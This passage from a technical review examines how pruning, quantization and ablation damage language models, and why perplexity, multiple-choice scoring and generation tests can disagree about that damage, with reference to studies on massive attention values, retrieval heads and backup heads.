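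LongPPL isn't better for every purpose either. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, wrote out solutions to arithmetic word problems in fourteen styles and trained Gemma-3 4B on each. They wanted to use how well the model predicted the solutions before this training to predict which style would produce the most accurate model. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the expected ordering, and LongPPL had 0.60 or 0.62, depending on the window length K. The solutions were short, averaging fewer than 256 tokens in six of the fourteen styles, so the larger of the two windows would usually have covered a whole solution, and there was little distant text to depend on. The experiment compares training texts, not damaged models, but it shows that discarding most of the tokens can discard useful information.

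### Massive values in queries and keys

These studies limit the context available to a model or compare models given different amounts of it. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (ICML 2025) reports an attempt to directly damage a model's use of the prompt while sparing the facts stored in its weights.

The targets are unusually large numbers in the queries and keys, the vectors that attention heads compare to decide which earlier tokens to read. For each head h and each dimension d of its query vector, the researchers combined the entries at all positions s in the prompt:

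M(h, d) = √( Σₛ q(s, h, d)² )

A value is massive if it is more than five times the average over the head's dimensions:

M(h, d) > 5 · (1/D) · Σ_{d′} M(h, d′)

D is the number of dimensions. If the average in a head is 12, any dimension above 60 counts. The same definition applies to keys.

Massive values appear in about the same dimensions in different heads, and the pattern is absent from the value vectors. The researchers link it to rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes position by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key. The angle grows in proportion to the token's position, so the dot product of a query and a key depends on how far apart their tokens are. In a head with 128 dimensions, the fastest pair turns 57 degrees per token and the slowest turns less than 7 degrees in 1,000 tokens. The massive values occur among the slow pairs, which carry little information about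 position, and the researchers infer that they carry meaning instead. They found no such concentration in OPT, GPT-2 or Jamba, which don't use RoPE.

In the main experiment, they replaced the massive values in the queries and keys with the average of all entries in the query or key tensor. They did this only while the model processed the prompt, not while it generated the answer, because disrupting both stages would have damaged its ability to produce language at all. As a control, they replaced the smallest values in the same way.

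The table shows the results for Llama3-8B, in per cent. AQUA, like GSM8K, contains mathematical word problems, and the passkey test hides a random number among filler sentences. IMDB asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and the last five rows are true-or-false or yes-or-no questions about facts. The last column shows what share of the intact model's advantage over guessing survived, assuming equal numbers of true and false statements.

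| Test | Intact | Smallest values replaced | Massive values replaced | Guessing | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.9 | 77.4 | 4.0 | About 0 | 5% |
| AQUA | 53.5 | 53.9 | 9.7 | 20 | None |
| Passkey, 6 digits in 128 tokens | 100 | 100 | 9.0 | About 0 | 9% |
| Passkey, 12 digits in 256 tokens | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | About 0 | None |
| Passkey, 48 digits in 1,024 tokens | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | About 0 | None |
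| IMDB | 95.4 | 95.4 | 11.0 | 50 | None |
| Cities | 99.4 | 99.4 | 88.2 | 50 | 77% |
| Sports | 95.0 | 94.5 | 74.5 | 50 | 54% |
| Art | 93.5 | 93.0 | 64.0 | 50 | 32% |
| Technology | 92.5 | 92.5 | 74.9 | 50 | 59% |
| Celebrity | 95.0 | 95.5 | 73.0 | 50 | 51% |

The researchers conclude that massive values are critical for understanding information in the prompt but only slightly affect the retrieval of stored facts. Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results.

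### Whether the damage is specific

The damage to factual recall was substantial. Guessing earns about 50% on true-or-false questions, so the fall in Art from 93.5% to 64.0% erased two-thirds of the advantage over guessing. On Cities, the best-preserved category, Llama3-8B lost 23% of that advantage and Gemma2-9B lost 47%.

The control doesn't establish that massive values have a special role, because replacing them disturbs the model much more than replacing the smallest values does. A head compares a query with a key by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. If both vectors have an entry of 20 in the same dimension, their product adds 400 to the sum, and replacing both entries with an average of 0.1 removes nearly all of it. If "smallest" means closest to zero, the control might turn two entries of 0.05 into 0.1, which changes the sum by 0.0075. Twenty such changes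 add up to only 0.15. A fair control would disturb other dimensions enough to change the attention scores by the same amount.

The researchers also did not test whether the models need the massive values to vary. Their method, which they call replacement by the mean, uses the mean of all entries, whereas mean ablation would give each entry its own average. Queries and keys usually contain both positive and negative numbers, so the overall mean is probably close to zero, which would explain why replacing the values with zeros had nearly the same effect and lowered the GSM8K score to 1.6%. When Sun and colleagues replaced each massive activation in the residual stream with its own average, the model was unharmed.

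The contrast between tasks is better evidence, since the same disturbance affected all of them. Answering a question about cities still required the altered model to read the question and reply in the right form, and it usually did both. But it failed almost completely at copying six digits from a 128-token prompt. If the model had been unable to process prompts at all, it would have done badly on both tests.

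But several of the other scores are too low to be explained by a failure to understand the reviews. A model that couldn't tell a good review from a bad one would still get about half of them right by always answering "positive" or "negative". A score of 11% means either that the model systematically swapped the two labels or that most of its answers were unusable. The paper's examples suggest unusable answers, since Gemma responded with an offer to help brainstorm a film and Llama repeated a version of its instructions.

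One of Qwen's failed answers suggests that the model used part of the prompt. It proposed a scene in which Lena, the main character, discusses Ingmar Bergman at a festival in Stockholm. The paper includes a review from the test that describes a Swedish student named Lena and mentions Stockholm and Bergman. If that review was the prompt, the model used its content but failed to follow the instruction.

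The AQUA result fits the same explanation, because 9.7% is about half the 20% expected from guessing among five options. An extra test, in which the models had to infer how A compares with C from how each compares with B, also fits. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on it fell from 77% to 3%, well below the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

GSM8K is also an unclear test of how well a model uses its prompt. The model has to take the numbers from the question and then calculate with them over several steps, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. Merullo and colleagues' edit damaged arithmetic but barely affected answers from a supplied text. A low score could therefore mean either that the model misread the question or that it can no longer do the arithmetic.

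The passkey test is the cleanest of the four tests because it needs neither stored facts nor arithmetic, but it is strict because every digit must be right. If a model copied each digit correctly 67% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all six right in 9% of cases and all twelve in less than 1%. Those figures are close to the observed scores, so a good deal of the ability to copy may have survived. Scoring each digit separately would show how much.

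### Conflicting information and models without RoPE

Two further experiments give more direct evidence on whether the models answer from the prompt or from their weights. In one, the researchers added a false statement to the questions about cities, for example that New York has become a city in the United Kingdom, and asked whether the city is still in the United States. They counted answers that matched the stored fact as correct, whereas a test of overriding would count answers that followed the prompt. The intact Llama and Qwen models scored about 50%, and the altered ones scored clearly higher.

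The researchers describe the intact models as guessing at random, but a model that always answered according to the prompt would also score 50% if half of the original statements were true and the added text contradicted only those. In either case, the altered models relied less on the added text and more on what they had learned in training. This supports the paper's main claim better than the IMDB scores do, because the model gives the same kind of answer about the same facts.

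The other experiment applied the disturbance to models without RoPE. Jamba-1.5-mini fell from 72.8% to 50.2% on GSM8K and from 96.5% to 75.2% on Cities. After the correction for guessing, it lost 31% of its ability on GSM8K and 46% on Cities, while Llama3-8B lost 95% on GSM8K and 23% on Cities. So GSM8K isn't always the more fragile test when the queries and keys are disturbed, and the pattern in Llama probably reflects something about how its attention works. The comparison depends mainly on Jamba, because the other model without RoPE, OPT-2.7B, could solve only 5% of the GSM8K problems before the disturbance.

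### What perplexity measured in this experiment

Perplexity was not blind to the damage. The table gives its value before and after the researchers replaced the massive values:

| Model | AQUA | GSM8K | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 3.21 → 10.34 | 4.17 → 8.35 | 8.38 → 112.61 |
| Gemma2-9B | 4.83 → 13.93 | 6.09 → 16.78 | 14.39 → 48.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.95 → 9.53 | 1.98 → 8.62 | 8.45 → 14.71 |

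However, the size of the rise in perplexity is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. On IMDB, Qwen's perplexity rose by 74% and its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 6.5%. On GSM8K, its perplexity more than quadrupled, but its accuracy fell proportionally less, from 86.6% to 16.1%.

These figures may also measure something different from the perplexities in the pruning studies. The paper's appendix lists several of the models' failed answers to IMDB questions, each with its own perplexity, from 9 to 356. This suggests that the researchers scored the models' own output, not a fixed test text. If so, they scored the intact and altered models on different texts, and a change in perplexity reflects both a change in the model and a change in what it wrote.

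Perplexity on a model's own output can also be low when the output is nonsense. The researchers quote an answer that repeated one phrase about divisibility over and over and had a perplexity of 2.99, because repeated text is easy to predict. They therefore added a "readability rate", based on judgements by people and GPT-4.

We therefore don't know how much perplexity on WikiText would have risen. It might have risen a lot, because a model only reads when it scores a fixed text, so the disturbance would affect every prediction and not only the reading of a prompt. The experiment shows that damage to the queries and keys can coincide with high perplexity, but it doesn't test whether ordinary perplexity would have revealed the loss.

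### Evidence from quantization

The researchers also compared three ways of quantizing Llama3-8B. With AWQ and SmoothQuant, which they describe as protecting massive values, the model did well on all tasks. With GPTQ, which has no such protection, it kept only about 75% of its original score on GSM8K and AQUA but nearly all of it on the factual questions. They take this as further evidence that massive values support the use of context.

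Damage to mathematical ability is a simpler explanation that fits the comparison equally well. The clearest losses were on the two mathematical tests. GPTQ also damaged mathematics but not MMLU in von Rad and colleagues' tests, and few of the errors that Ye and colleagues sorted came from taking the wrong figure from the prompt. The three quantization methods also differ in many ways other than how they treat massive values. To separate the explanations, one could change only the massive values in a quantized model and repeat a copying test.

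### Heads that retrieve and heads that infer a task

Replacing massive values disturbs many heads at once. Other researchers have removed individual heads, which gives a narrower view of how models use the prompt. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy from the prompt. They hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that required the model to repeat it. They counted a word from the hidden sentence as copied by a head if the model wrote that word while the head's strongest attention was on the same word in the prompt. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence it copied this way.

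Fewer than 5% of heads qualified as retrieval heads. When Wu and colleagues switched them off, the models stopped finding the hidden sentence and often made up an answer. Switching off other heads at random did little harm. This control is fairer than replacing the smallest values, because it removes the same kind of component, though a random head may also be less active. Switching off the retrieval heads harmed written-out reasoning, in which a model keeps referring back to the question, more than answers that came directly from the weights. GSM8K therefore partly tests the use of context, but a model can fail it for other reasons.

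Besides copying from a prompt, a model can infer a task from it. If a prompt lists several words with their opposites and ends with "hot", the model has to infer the task to produce "cold", which appears nowhere in the text. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared two kinds of attention head that might be responsible. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If "Margaret Hale" appeared earlier and "Margaret" comes up again, an induction head attends to "Hale" and makes it more likely to come next. Function vector heads carry a summary of the task. Inserting their average output from many antonym prompts while the model processes an unrelated prompt can make it produce an antonym.

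Yin and Steinhardt removed each kind from twelve models and measured the damage by accuracy on tasks that the model had to infer from a few examples, and by how much the log loss fell from early in a text to late in it, for instance from the 50th token to the 500th. Researchers had often used this drop to measure in-context learning, since a model that uses its context should predict better as the context grows.

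Accuracy depended mainly on function vector heads, especially in the larger models, while the difference in loss depended more on induction heads. This is probably because ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, so copying them lowers the average loss, whereas few of its tokens require a model to infer an unstated task from examples. Pruning heads by their effect on loss could therefore keep the heads that copy and delete those the model needs to learn a new task from its prompt.

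## How the format of a test changes the damage it reports

When Yin and Steinhardt removed attention heads, the kind of head that seemed to matter most depended on whether they measured log loss or accuracy. Accuracy also depends on how the researcher scores the answers. For example, the 8-bit Vicuna-7B lost more of its score when it had to write answers than when it chose them from a list. Two researchers who use the same questions can therefore disagree about whether an intervention did any harm.

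### Three ways to score the same question

The scorer can compare the probabilities of the option letters, in which case the model generates no text. The prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D and ends with "Answer:", and the scorer takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as the next token.

The scorer can also compare full answers. It attaches each option to the question, calculates the perplexity of each resulting text, and picks the option with the lowest, as Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models*. Perplexity only ranks the options, so it can rise for all of them without changing the score.

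In a generation test, the model writes its own answer one token at a time, and a program, a person or another model checks it. With greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token.

Suppose the question is "Which river flows through Budapest?" and each river is one token. The (invented) probabilities before and after pruning are:

| Answer | Intact model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
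| Danube (correct) | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Tisza | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Rhine | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Elbe | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Loire | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Anything else | 0.06 | 0.13 |

If the test offers the Danube, the Rhine, the Elbe and the Loire, the pruned model still chooses correctly, because it gives the Danube five times the probability of the next option. If the model has to write the answer, it writes "Tisza", another river in Hungary. The same damage therefore goes undetected in the multiple-choice test but counts as a complete failure in the generation test. The log loss on the correct answer rises from 0.16 to 1.20 nats, so perplexity on this token would have revealed the damage that the multiple-choice score missed. The multiple-choice result also depends on which options are offered. If the Tisza had replaced the Loire, the pruned model would have failed both tests.

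Comparing the probabilities of the answer letters requires even less of a model. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, found that the letters were usually not among a model's most probable next tokens. A letter with a probability of 0.004 counts as the model's answer if the others each have 0.001, even if the model would have written something else.

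### Layers that look dispensable

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, applied all three kinds of scoring to MMLU. They removed layers one at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and measured accuracy after each removal. When they compared letters or full answers, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and later layers also lowered accuracy substantially. The questions and layers were the same, so the difference must come from how the models had to answer.

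The other experiments in the study give an idea of the sizes involved:

| Test and model | Scoring | Largest drop in accuracy | Layers that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, LLaMA | Likelihood | 30 to 50 points, depending on the score | Early |
| MathQA, LLaMA | Likelihood | 6 to 8 points | Early, some middle |
| Looking up a value by its key, LLaMA | Likelihood | 80 points | First few |
| GSM8K, LLaMA | Generation | 60 points or more | Early and middle |
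| GSM8K, Qwen3 | Generation | More than 50 points | Several, including 6, 23 and 35 |

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. But they scored the knowledge and retrieval tests by likelihood and the reasoning test by generation. Their MMLU experiment suggests that scoring by generation makes the deeper layers look important even when the questions stay the same. The difference in scoring may therefore explain part of the difference they found between knowledge and reasoning.

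He and colleagues found a similar contrast when they removed eight attention blocks or eight feed-forward blocks from Mistral-7B-Instruct. NQ-Open is the closed-book version of NaturalQuestions.

| Test | Format | Intact | Without 8 attention blocks | Without 8 feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice | 62.1% | 62.0% | 59.1% |
| NQ-Open | Written | 27.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |
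| GSM8K | Written | 48.4% | 36.2% | 0.0% |

Both MMLU and NQ-Open depend heavily on stored facts. Without the eight feed-forward blocks, the model kept 92% of its advantage over guessing on MMLU but only 7% of its score on NQ-Open. Guessing can't explain a gap that large, although the questions also differ in subject and difficulty.

Damage lowers scores on some written tests more than on others. Chen and colleagues removed about a quarter of Llama2-7B and trained a small network to replace the missing layers. The repaired model kept 93% of the original's average score on twelve multiple-choice tests and 77% on three written ones. Among the written tests, the summarization score fell only from 19.4 to 18.6, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 16.5% to about 2%.

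### How errors build up as a model writes

A model that answers a multiple-choice question with a letter makes only one prediction, but a model that writes out its answer can accumulate errors from token to token. Suppose an altered model prefers a different token from the intact model at 1% of positions. A 20-token answer then has an 18% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 300-token solution to a mathematical problem has a 95% chance. Many of these tokens will be harmless synonyms. But after the first one, the altered model is continuing a text that the intact model would not have written, so further differences become more likely.

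He and colleagues observed this in Qwen-2.5-7B with eight of its attention blocks removed. The damaged model's predictions were much closer to the intact model's at the first generated token than at later tokens. It did about as well as the original on multiple-choice tests, but when given a simple word problem about selling clips, it began a sensible sentence and then wrote strings of digits and stray symbols.

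They also give a formula for the disturbance at a single step. If Δz is the change in the model's scores before the softmax, and T is the temperature,

KL(p‖q) ≈ Var_p(Δz) / (2T²)

The variance weights each token by its probability under the intact model, so changes to the likeliest tokens count most. Adding the same amount to every score has no effect. He et al. argue that the softmax amplifies small disturbances, because the two models' scores looked similar before the softmax but their probabilities after it did not. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a component shared by all the scores can keep their similarity measure high, even though the softmax ignores that component. The more important difference between the two kinds of test is probably that generation feeds each predicted token into the next prediction.

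Two other studies fit this account. *SparseDecoding* (2026) reports that the gap between a pruned model's internal activity and the original's grows quickly over the first generated tokens, so it proposes calibrating pruning on generated text. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), removing even a few layers could ruin long chains of reasoning while scores on knowledge tasks stayed stable. The pruned models fell into loops and reconsidered their work less often.

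### What retraining leaves broken

If the damage were only clumsy writing, a little retraining might repair it. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They removed about a quarter of the layers from each of four models, then trained each pruned model on the intact version's answers to a large set of prompts. The table shows the retrained models' scores as a share of the original scores. The written tests cover mathematics, programming and summarization.

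| Model | Multiple-choice tests | Written tests | GSM8K alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9% | 45.5% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3% | 63.4% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5% | 46.8% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1% | 42.1% | 39.5% |

These percentages include points a model could get by guessing. If we count only the points above that level, Llama's 90% falls to about 76%, the same as its share on GSM8K, though much of the drop comes from one test on which even the intact model barely beat guessing. Qwen's share falls to about 64%, which is still nearly twice its share on GSM8K. So the gap is real in Qwen, but the usual percentages exaggerate it.

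Shrestha and colleagues found that errors in basic arithmetic and program syntax survived retraining. One pruned model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens laying 6 eggs a day, but then gave 32 × 6 as 364 and 364 × 7 as 2,448, both of which are wrong. In programs, models left variables undefined or closed a square bracket with a round one, and one wrong bracket is enough to stop a program from running.

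The researchers tested whether the arithmetic failed only because the models had to write long solutions. They asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only whether the right digit was the most probable next token. Pruning cut average accuracy to 29%. After retraining, Llama reached only 50%, compared with 60% before pruning. Errors can't build up over a single token, so the models had become worse at calculation itself. Repetitive text didn't explain the losses either, because removing certain single layers from Qwen and Llama caused steep drops in mathematics and programming while the writing remained fluent.

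It is unclear how permanent this damage is. Shrestha and colleagues also retrained all the weights of pruned models on GSM8K's own training problems, which they considered a more favourable test. The pruned Llama's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. But it had reached 60.1% with the more varied prompts used for the table, so 51.5% was not the most it could recover. The researchers claim only that recovery is hard with limited data and computing power.

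### Answers that are gone and answers that are outranked

In the Budapest example, the model still has the right answer but ranks another one above it. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often pruned models fail in this way.

The researchers removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda and tested it on 200 questions in each of nine languages. Using several languages gave them a wide range of damage from one intervention, since accuracy on written answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. For each question, the model wrote an answer unaided, then wrote one after seeing four candidates, and the researchers also compared the probabilities it assigned to those candidates. They then took the questions that the intact model had got right both in writing and by comparison, and checked each one after pruning. They treated failure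 in both formats as evidence that the answer was lost, and failure only in writing as evidence that it was outranked.

Few questions fell into the first group. The pruned model failed only the written version of 12% of the English questions, 34% of the Russian, 35% of the Arabic, 39% of the Swahili and 50% of the Bengali. In these cases, the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth out of about 152,000. For questions that the intact model also failed, the median rank was 17.

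The model also produced many of the missing answers when it had more than one attempt. On a subset of 900 questions, pruning lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model gave only its most probable answer. The share of questions it answered correctly at least once in ten random attempts fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for programming. Pruning sharply reduced success on the first attempt, but a hundred attempts still produced some working programs.

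Ten attempts can show that a model is still able to produce an answer, however, but they barely measure how much less likely that answer has become. If the probability of a right answer falls from 0.60 to 0.30 per attempt, the chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts falls only from nearly 100% to 97%. Of the 560 questions that the pruned model got wrong on its single attempt, ten more attempts produced a right answer to 30%, though the intact model had also missed many of those questions.

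The study's scoring could mark true answers wrong. In its own example, the models were asked when explorers discovered the Azores. The intact model wrote "Around 1427", and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The scorer looked for the reference answer within each reply, so it marked the second one wrong, though 1427 is in the 15th century. Some of the outranked answers may have ranked below vaguer answers that were also true.

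A larger problem is that every prompt included a passage containing the answer. The wrong candidates were the right answers to other questions, so few of them would have appeared in the passage. A model could often have chosen correctly by looking for the candidate that did. Using wrong candidates with similar spelling made little difference to the results, but these came from the same pool. The study is good evidence that pruning can leave a model able to match an answer to a text but unable to write it. It doesn't establish that a pruned model still stores facts in its weights and merely ranks them below other answers, because the model didn't need to recall any facts.

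The pattern also depended on the model. It was strong in Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, but among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the two largest clearly lost more when writing answers than when choosing them. In the smaller ones, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as performance on written answers, so these models seem to have lost more of the ability.

### Broken formatting and answers that never stop

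Defenders of multiple-choice tests can reply that generation tests don't separate lost knowledge from badly presented answers. A model may retain the relevant knowledge but put its answer in the wrong place, leave out a bracket that the scoring program requires, or keep writing until it reaches the length limit, as many pruned models did on the financial tasks. One of Wen and colleagues' own results supports this. Adding a single solved example to the prompt shrank the gap between the intact and the pruned model from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The example can't have restored any weights, but it may have made the right answer more probable or only indicated what kind of answer to give.

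Wang and Bagci (2026) measured the two effects separately in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*. They damaged eight models in seven ways and set sixteen short tasks in four formats: choosing an answer, writing it, writing it inside a data structure called JSON, and writing it twice in a fixed template. After correcting for guessing, they described the share of ability left at each level of damage by

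share left = exp(−n · h)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task in that format. If n is twice as large, the share left is squared, so 80% becomes 64%. They scored the answers strictly, which required the right format, and then leniently, which required only that the answer be present. The table applies their typical fragilities under random damage to a model that keeps 80% of its ability to choose:

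| Format | Left under strict scoring | Left under lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | 80% | 80% |
| Writing the answer | 72% | 72% |
| Writing it in JSON | 57% | 69% |
| Writing it twice | 17% | 65% |

Most of the extra loss in the last two rows comes from the template, as the defender argues. But writing an answer remains more fragile than choosing one even when the scorer ignores format, though the gap is much smaller than the contrast between MMLU and NQ-Open in Mistral would suggest. Some of the sixteen tasks, such as naming capital cities, depend on recall, so this study provides evidence about stored facts, which Wen and colleagues' study does not.

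Strict scoring can even turn damage into an apparent gain. In *Prune, Don't Merge*, Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026) tested compressed models on the work of a web-hosting company, including writing complete marketing emails in HTML. One model was Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Under the company's rules, an email scored zero if it lacked certain elements. The intact model often left out the page's outer wrapper and averaged 26.1 points out of 100. With a quarter of its experts removed, it averaged 51.3. When the researchers relaxed the rules on the wrapper and the unsubscribe link, the intact model scored 70.2 and the pruned model 71.1, so nearly all of the apparent gain came from meeting those rules more often.

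Removing half the experts lowered the relaxed score to 45.3, and 92% of the loss came from emails that broke a basic requirement. Among emails that met every requirement, average quality fell only from 79.2 to 76.5, though these may have been the easier assignments. The share of emails too wide for a phone screen rose from 10.0% to 35.1%, and the number that ran to the length limit rose from 6 to 102 out of 2,000. Someone studying what the experts do might treat these as failures of format, but the company's customers would still receive broken emails.

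Testers can reduce the confusion by showing the model a solved example, stopping it at the end of its first answer, or allowing only tokens that fit the required structure. They can also search the whole response for the answer, but this can introduce errors. Ning and colleagues compared a strict scorer for GSM8K, which reads the number after a fixed marker, with a flexible one that accepts numbers found elsewhere. After pruning, the flexible scorer sometimes picked up a later, irrelevant number, so it was not always more lenient. By contrast, Shrestha and colleagues found that Mistral without its layer 24 kept rambling after a valid answer but lost no marks.

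A test that scores only final answers can miss changes in the reasoning behind correct ones. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined more than 30,000 outputs from five kinds of model. Quantization lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 points, but it noticeably changed the kinds of mistakes in the reasoning.

### Which format answers which question

The right format depends on what the researcher wants to know about the intervention:

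| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Can the model still tell the right answer from particular wrong ones? | Compare the probabilities of full answers |
| Is the right answer still close to the top? | Find the rank of its first token, or sample several answers |
| Will users get the right answer? | Let the model write, with the prompt and settings that users will have |
| Did the content fail or only the format? | Score the same written answers strictly and leniently |
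| Did one operation fail or the long chain around it? | Test the operation alone, with a one-token answer |

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the option letters takes little compute and suits researchers who want to exclude text generation from the measurement, but it is a poor basis for concluding that the model doesn't need a layer.

Any comparison between two abilities should test both in the same format. Wang and Bagci point out that abilities reported as fragile were usually tested with written answers and strict scoring, while those reported as robust were usually tested with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing alone gives a high score. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared closed-book and open-book questions, because the models wrote their answers to both.

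A model may still retain a fact even if it fails a closed-book question about it in every format. A correct answer is easier to interpret if the model couldn't have guessed it or found it in the prompt.

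## What selective damage shows about a component's function

Researchers often test a damaged model to learn what the missing part did. They remove a component, find that ability A has failed and ability B has survived, and conclude that the component serves A. That conclusion rests on several premises:

- The intervention removed the component's contribution and did nothing else.
- Both tests had room to register a loss.
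- A is not just the harder ability, the one that would fail first after any damage.
- Removing other components of the same size would not have had the same effect.
- No other component took over the missing work and hid part of the loss.

If any of these is false, the scores can be accurate and the conclusion wrong.

### Single and double dissociation

Psychologists faced the same problem with brain injuries. In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber considered lesions that impair a patient's ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* that Teuber saw this might mean only that sight is more vulnerable to damage in that area. Damage to a single reading system could explain why a patient can read common words but not rare ones, because rare words are harder to read.

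In a single dissociation, one ability fails while another survives. Jin and colleagues found this with every pruning method they tried, as closed-book recall failed at a lower sparsity than the ability to use supplied passages. The model may store facts differently from the ability to use passages, or recall may be more fragile.

Teuber's remedy was to look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. Together, the two patients form a double dissociation. The classic example is HM and KF. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. KF, who had a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Because their impairments were opposite, they cannot be explained simply by one kind of memory being harder than the other.

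Even two opposite patterns can mislead. In this invented example, a single system supports both abilities, and one intervention damages it more than the other:

| Damage | Recall | Use of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 70% | 95% |
| Severe | 40% | 10% |

Recall is weaker than use of the prompt after mild damage but stronger after severe damage. Severe damage lowered both scores, however, and the reversal can be explained without two separate systems, because recall declines steadily as damage grows, while use of the prompt holds up at first and then collapses.

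A crossover rules out the possibility that two interventions differ only in how much damage they do. In a crossover, one intervention leaves recall higher and the other leaves use of the prompt higher. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof. Suppose both scores depend on a single amount of damage and never rise as it grows. Then the first intervention must have done less damage than the second, because it left recall higher. But the second must also have done less damage than the first, because it left use of the prompt higher, which is a contradiction.

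The experiments on language models rarely meet this standard. Replacing massive values harmed use of the prompt more than recall, while pruning did the reverse. But replacing massive values also harmed recall, and the two experiments used different models and tests. Two of the edits to OLMo-2, which resulted in similar perplexity, come closer. BalancedSubnet preserved much more recall, while the curvature edit scored only 1.2 points higher when the prompt included a page.

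A crossover doesn't prove that the model has separate parts for the two abilities either. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), Plaut examined a network that pronounces written words through their meaning and has no separable components. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, concrete words had more features of meaning in Plaut's network than abstract words did, so they benefited more from its recurrent connections. Cutting those connections harmed concrete words more, and cutting the feed-forward connections harmed abstract words more. The network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, but to different degrees. The same could easily be true of a transformer, in which every token passes through every layer.

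Chance can also produce a double dissociation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett argue that the apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network came from the tails of a bell curve. Someone who ablates hundreds of heads and reports the most striking pair is sampling those tails. Davies answers such objections by treating a double dissociation as support for whichever explanation best accounts for all the evidence, not as proof.

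### Backup components

An ablation can also do too little harm. The best-known case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time across 100,000 such sentences.

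They traced most of this ability to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which works in roughly three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) steer later heads away from the repeated name.
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The logit difference, ln p(Mary) − ln p(John), measured performance. It averaged 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John".

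The three name movers normally do most of the copying, but when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all of them at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over. Judging by the small drop alone, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

The circuit also has negative heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measures how much each later head contributes to the repair. If x is a head's contribution to the logit difference before the ablation and y its contribution afterwards, then

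share of repair = (y − x) / Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum covers all the heads after the name movers. Suppose a backup head goes from 0.2 to 0.8 and a negative head from −1.0 to −0.6. The backup head accounts for 60% of the repair and the negative head for 40%, though the negative head still opposes the right answer.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups arose from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation between attention layers in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. Their tests involved factual recall, so backups could also hide a component's role in recall. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports self-repair in many later layers of several models, though it is imperfect and varies between attention heads.

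The harm from ablating a component can fade before it reaches the model's output. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes attention heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of ambiguous words. In a 410-million-parameter model, ablating these heads did slightly more harm than ablating other heads, on average across layers, but the difference had disappeared by the final layers. A small effect on the output is therefore weak evidence that a component has no role. A stronger test also removes the components suspected of compensating for its loss.

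### Harm from unfamiliar inputs

An ablation can also cause more damage than the loss of the component's function would. Later layers are trained on the values that earlier layers normally produce, and a value that never occurred in training can disrupt them even if the missing component carried no useful information. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason that zero ablation is too aggressive for finding circuits.

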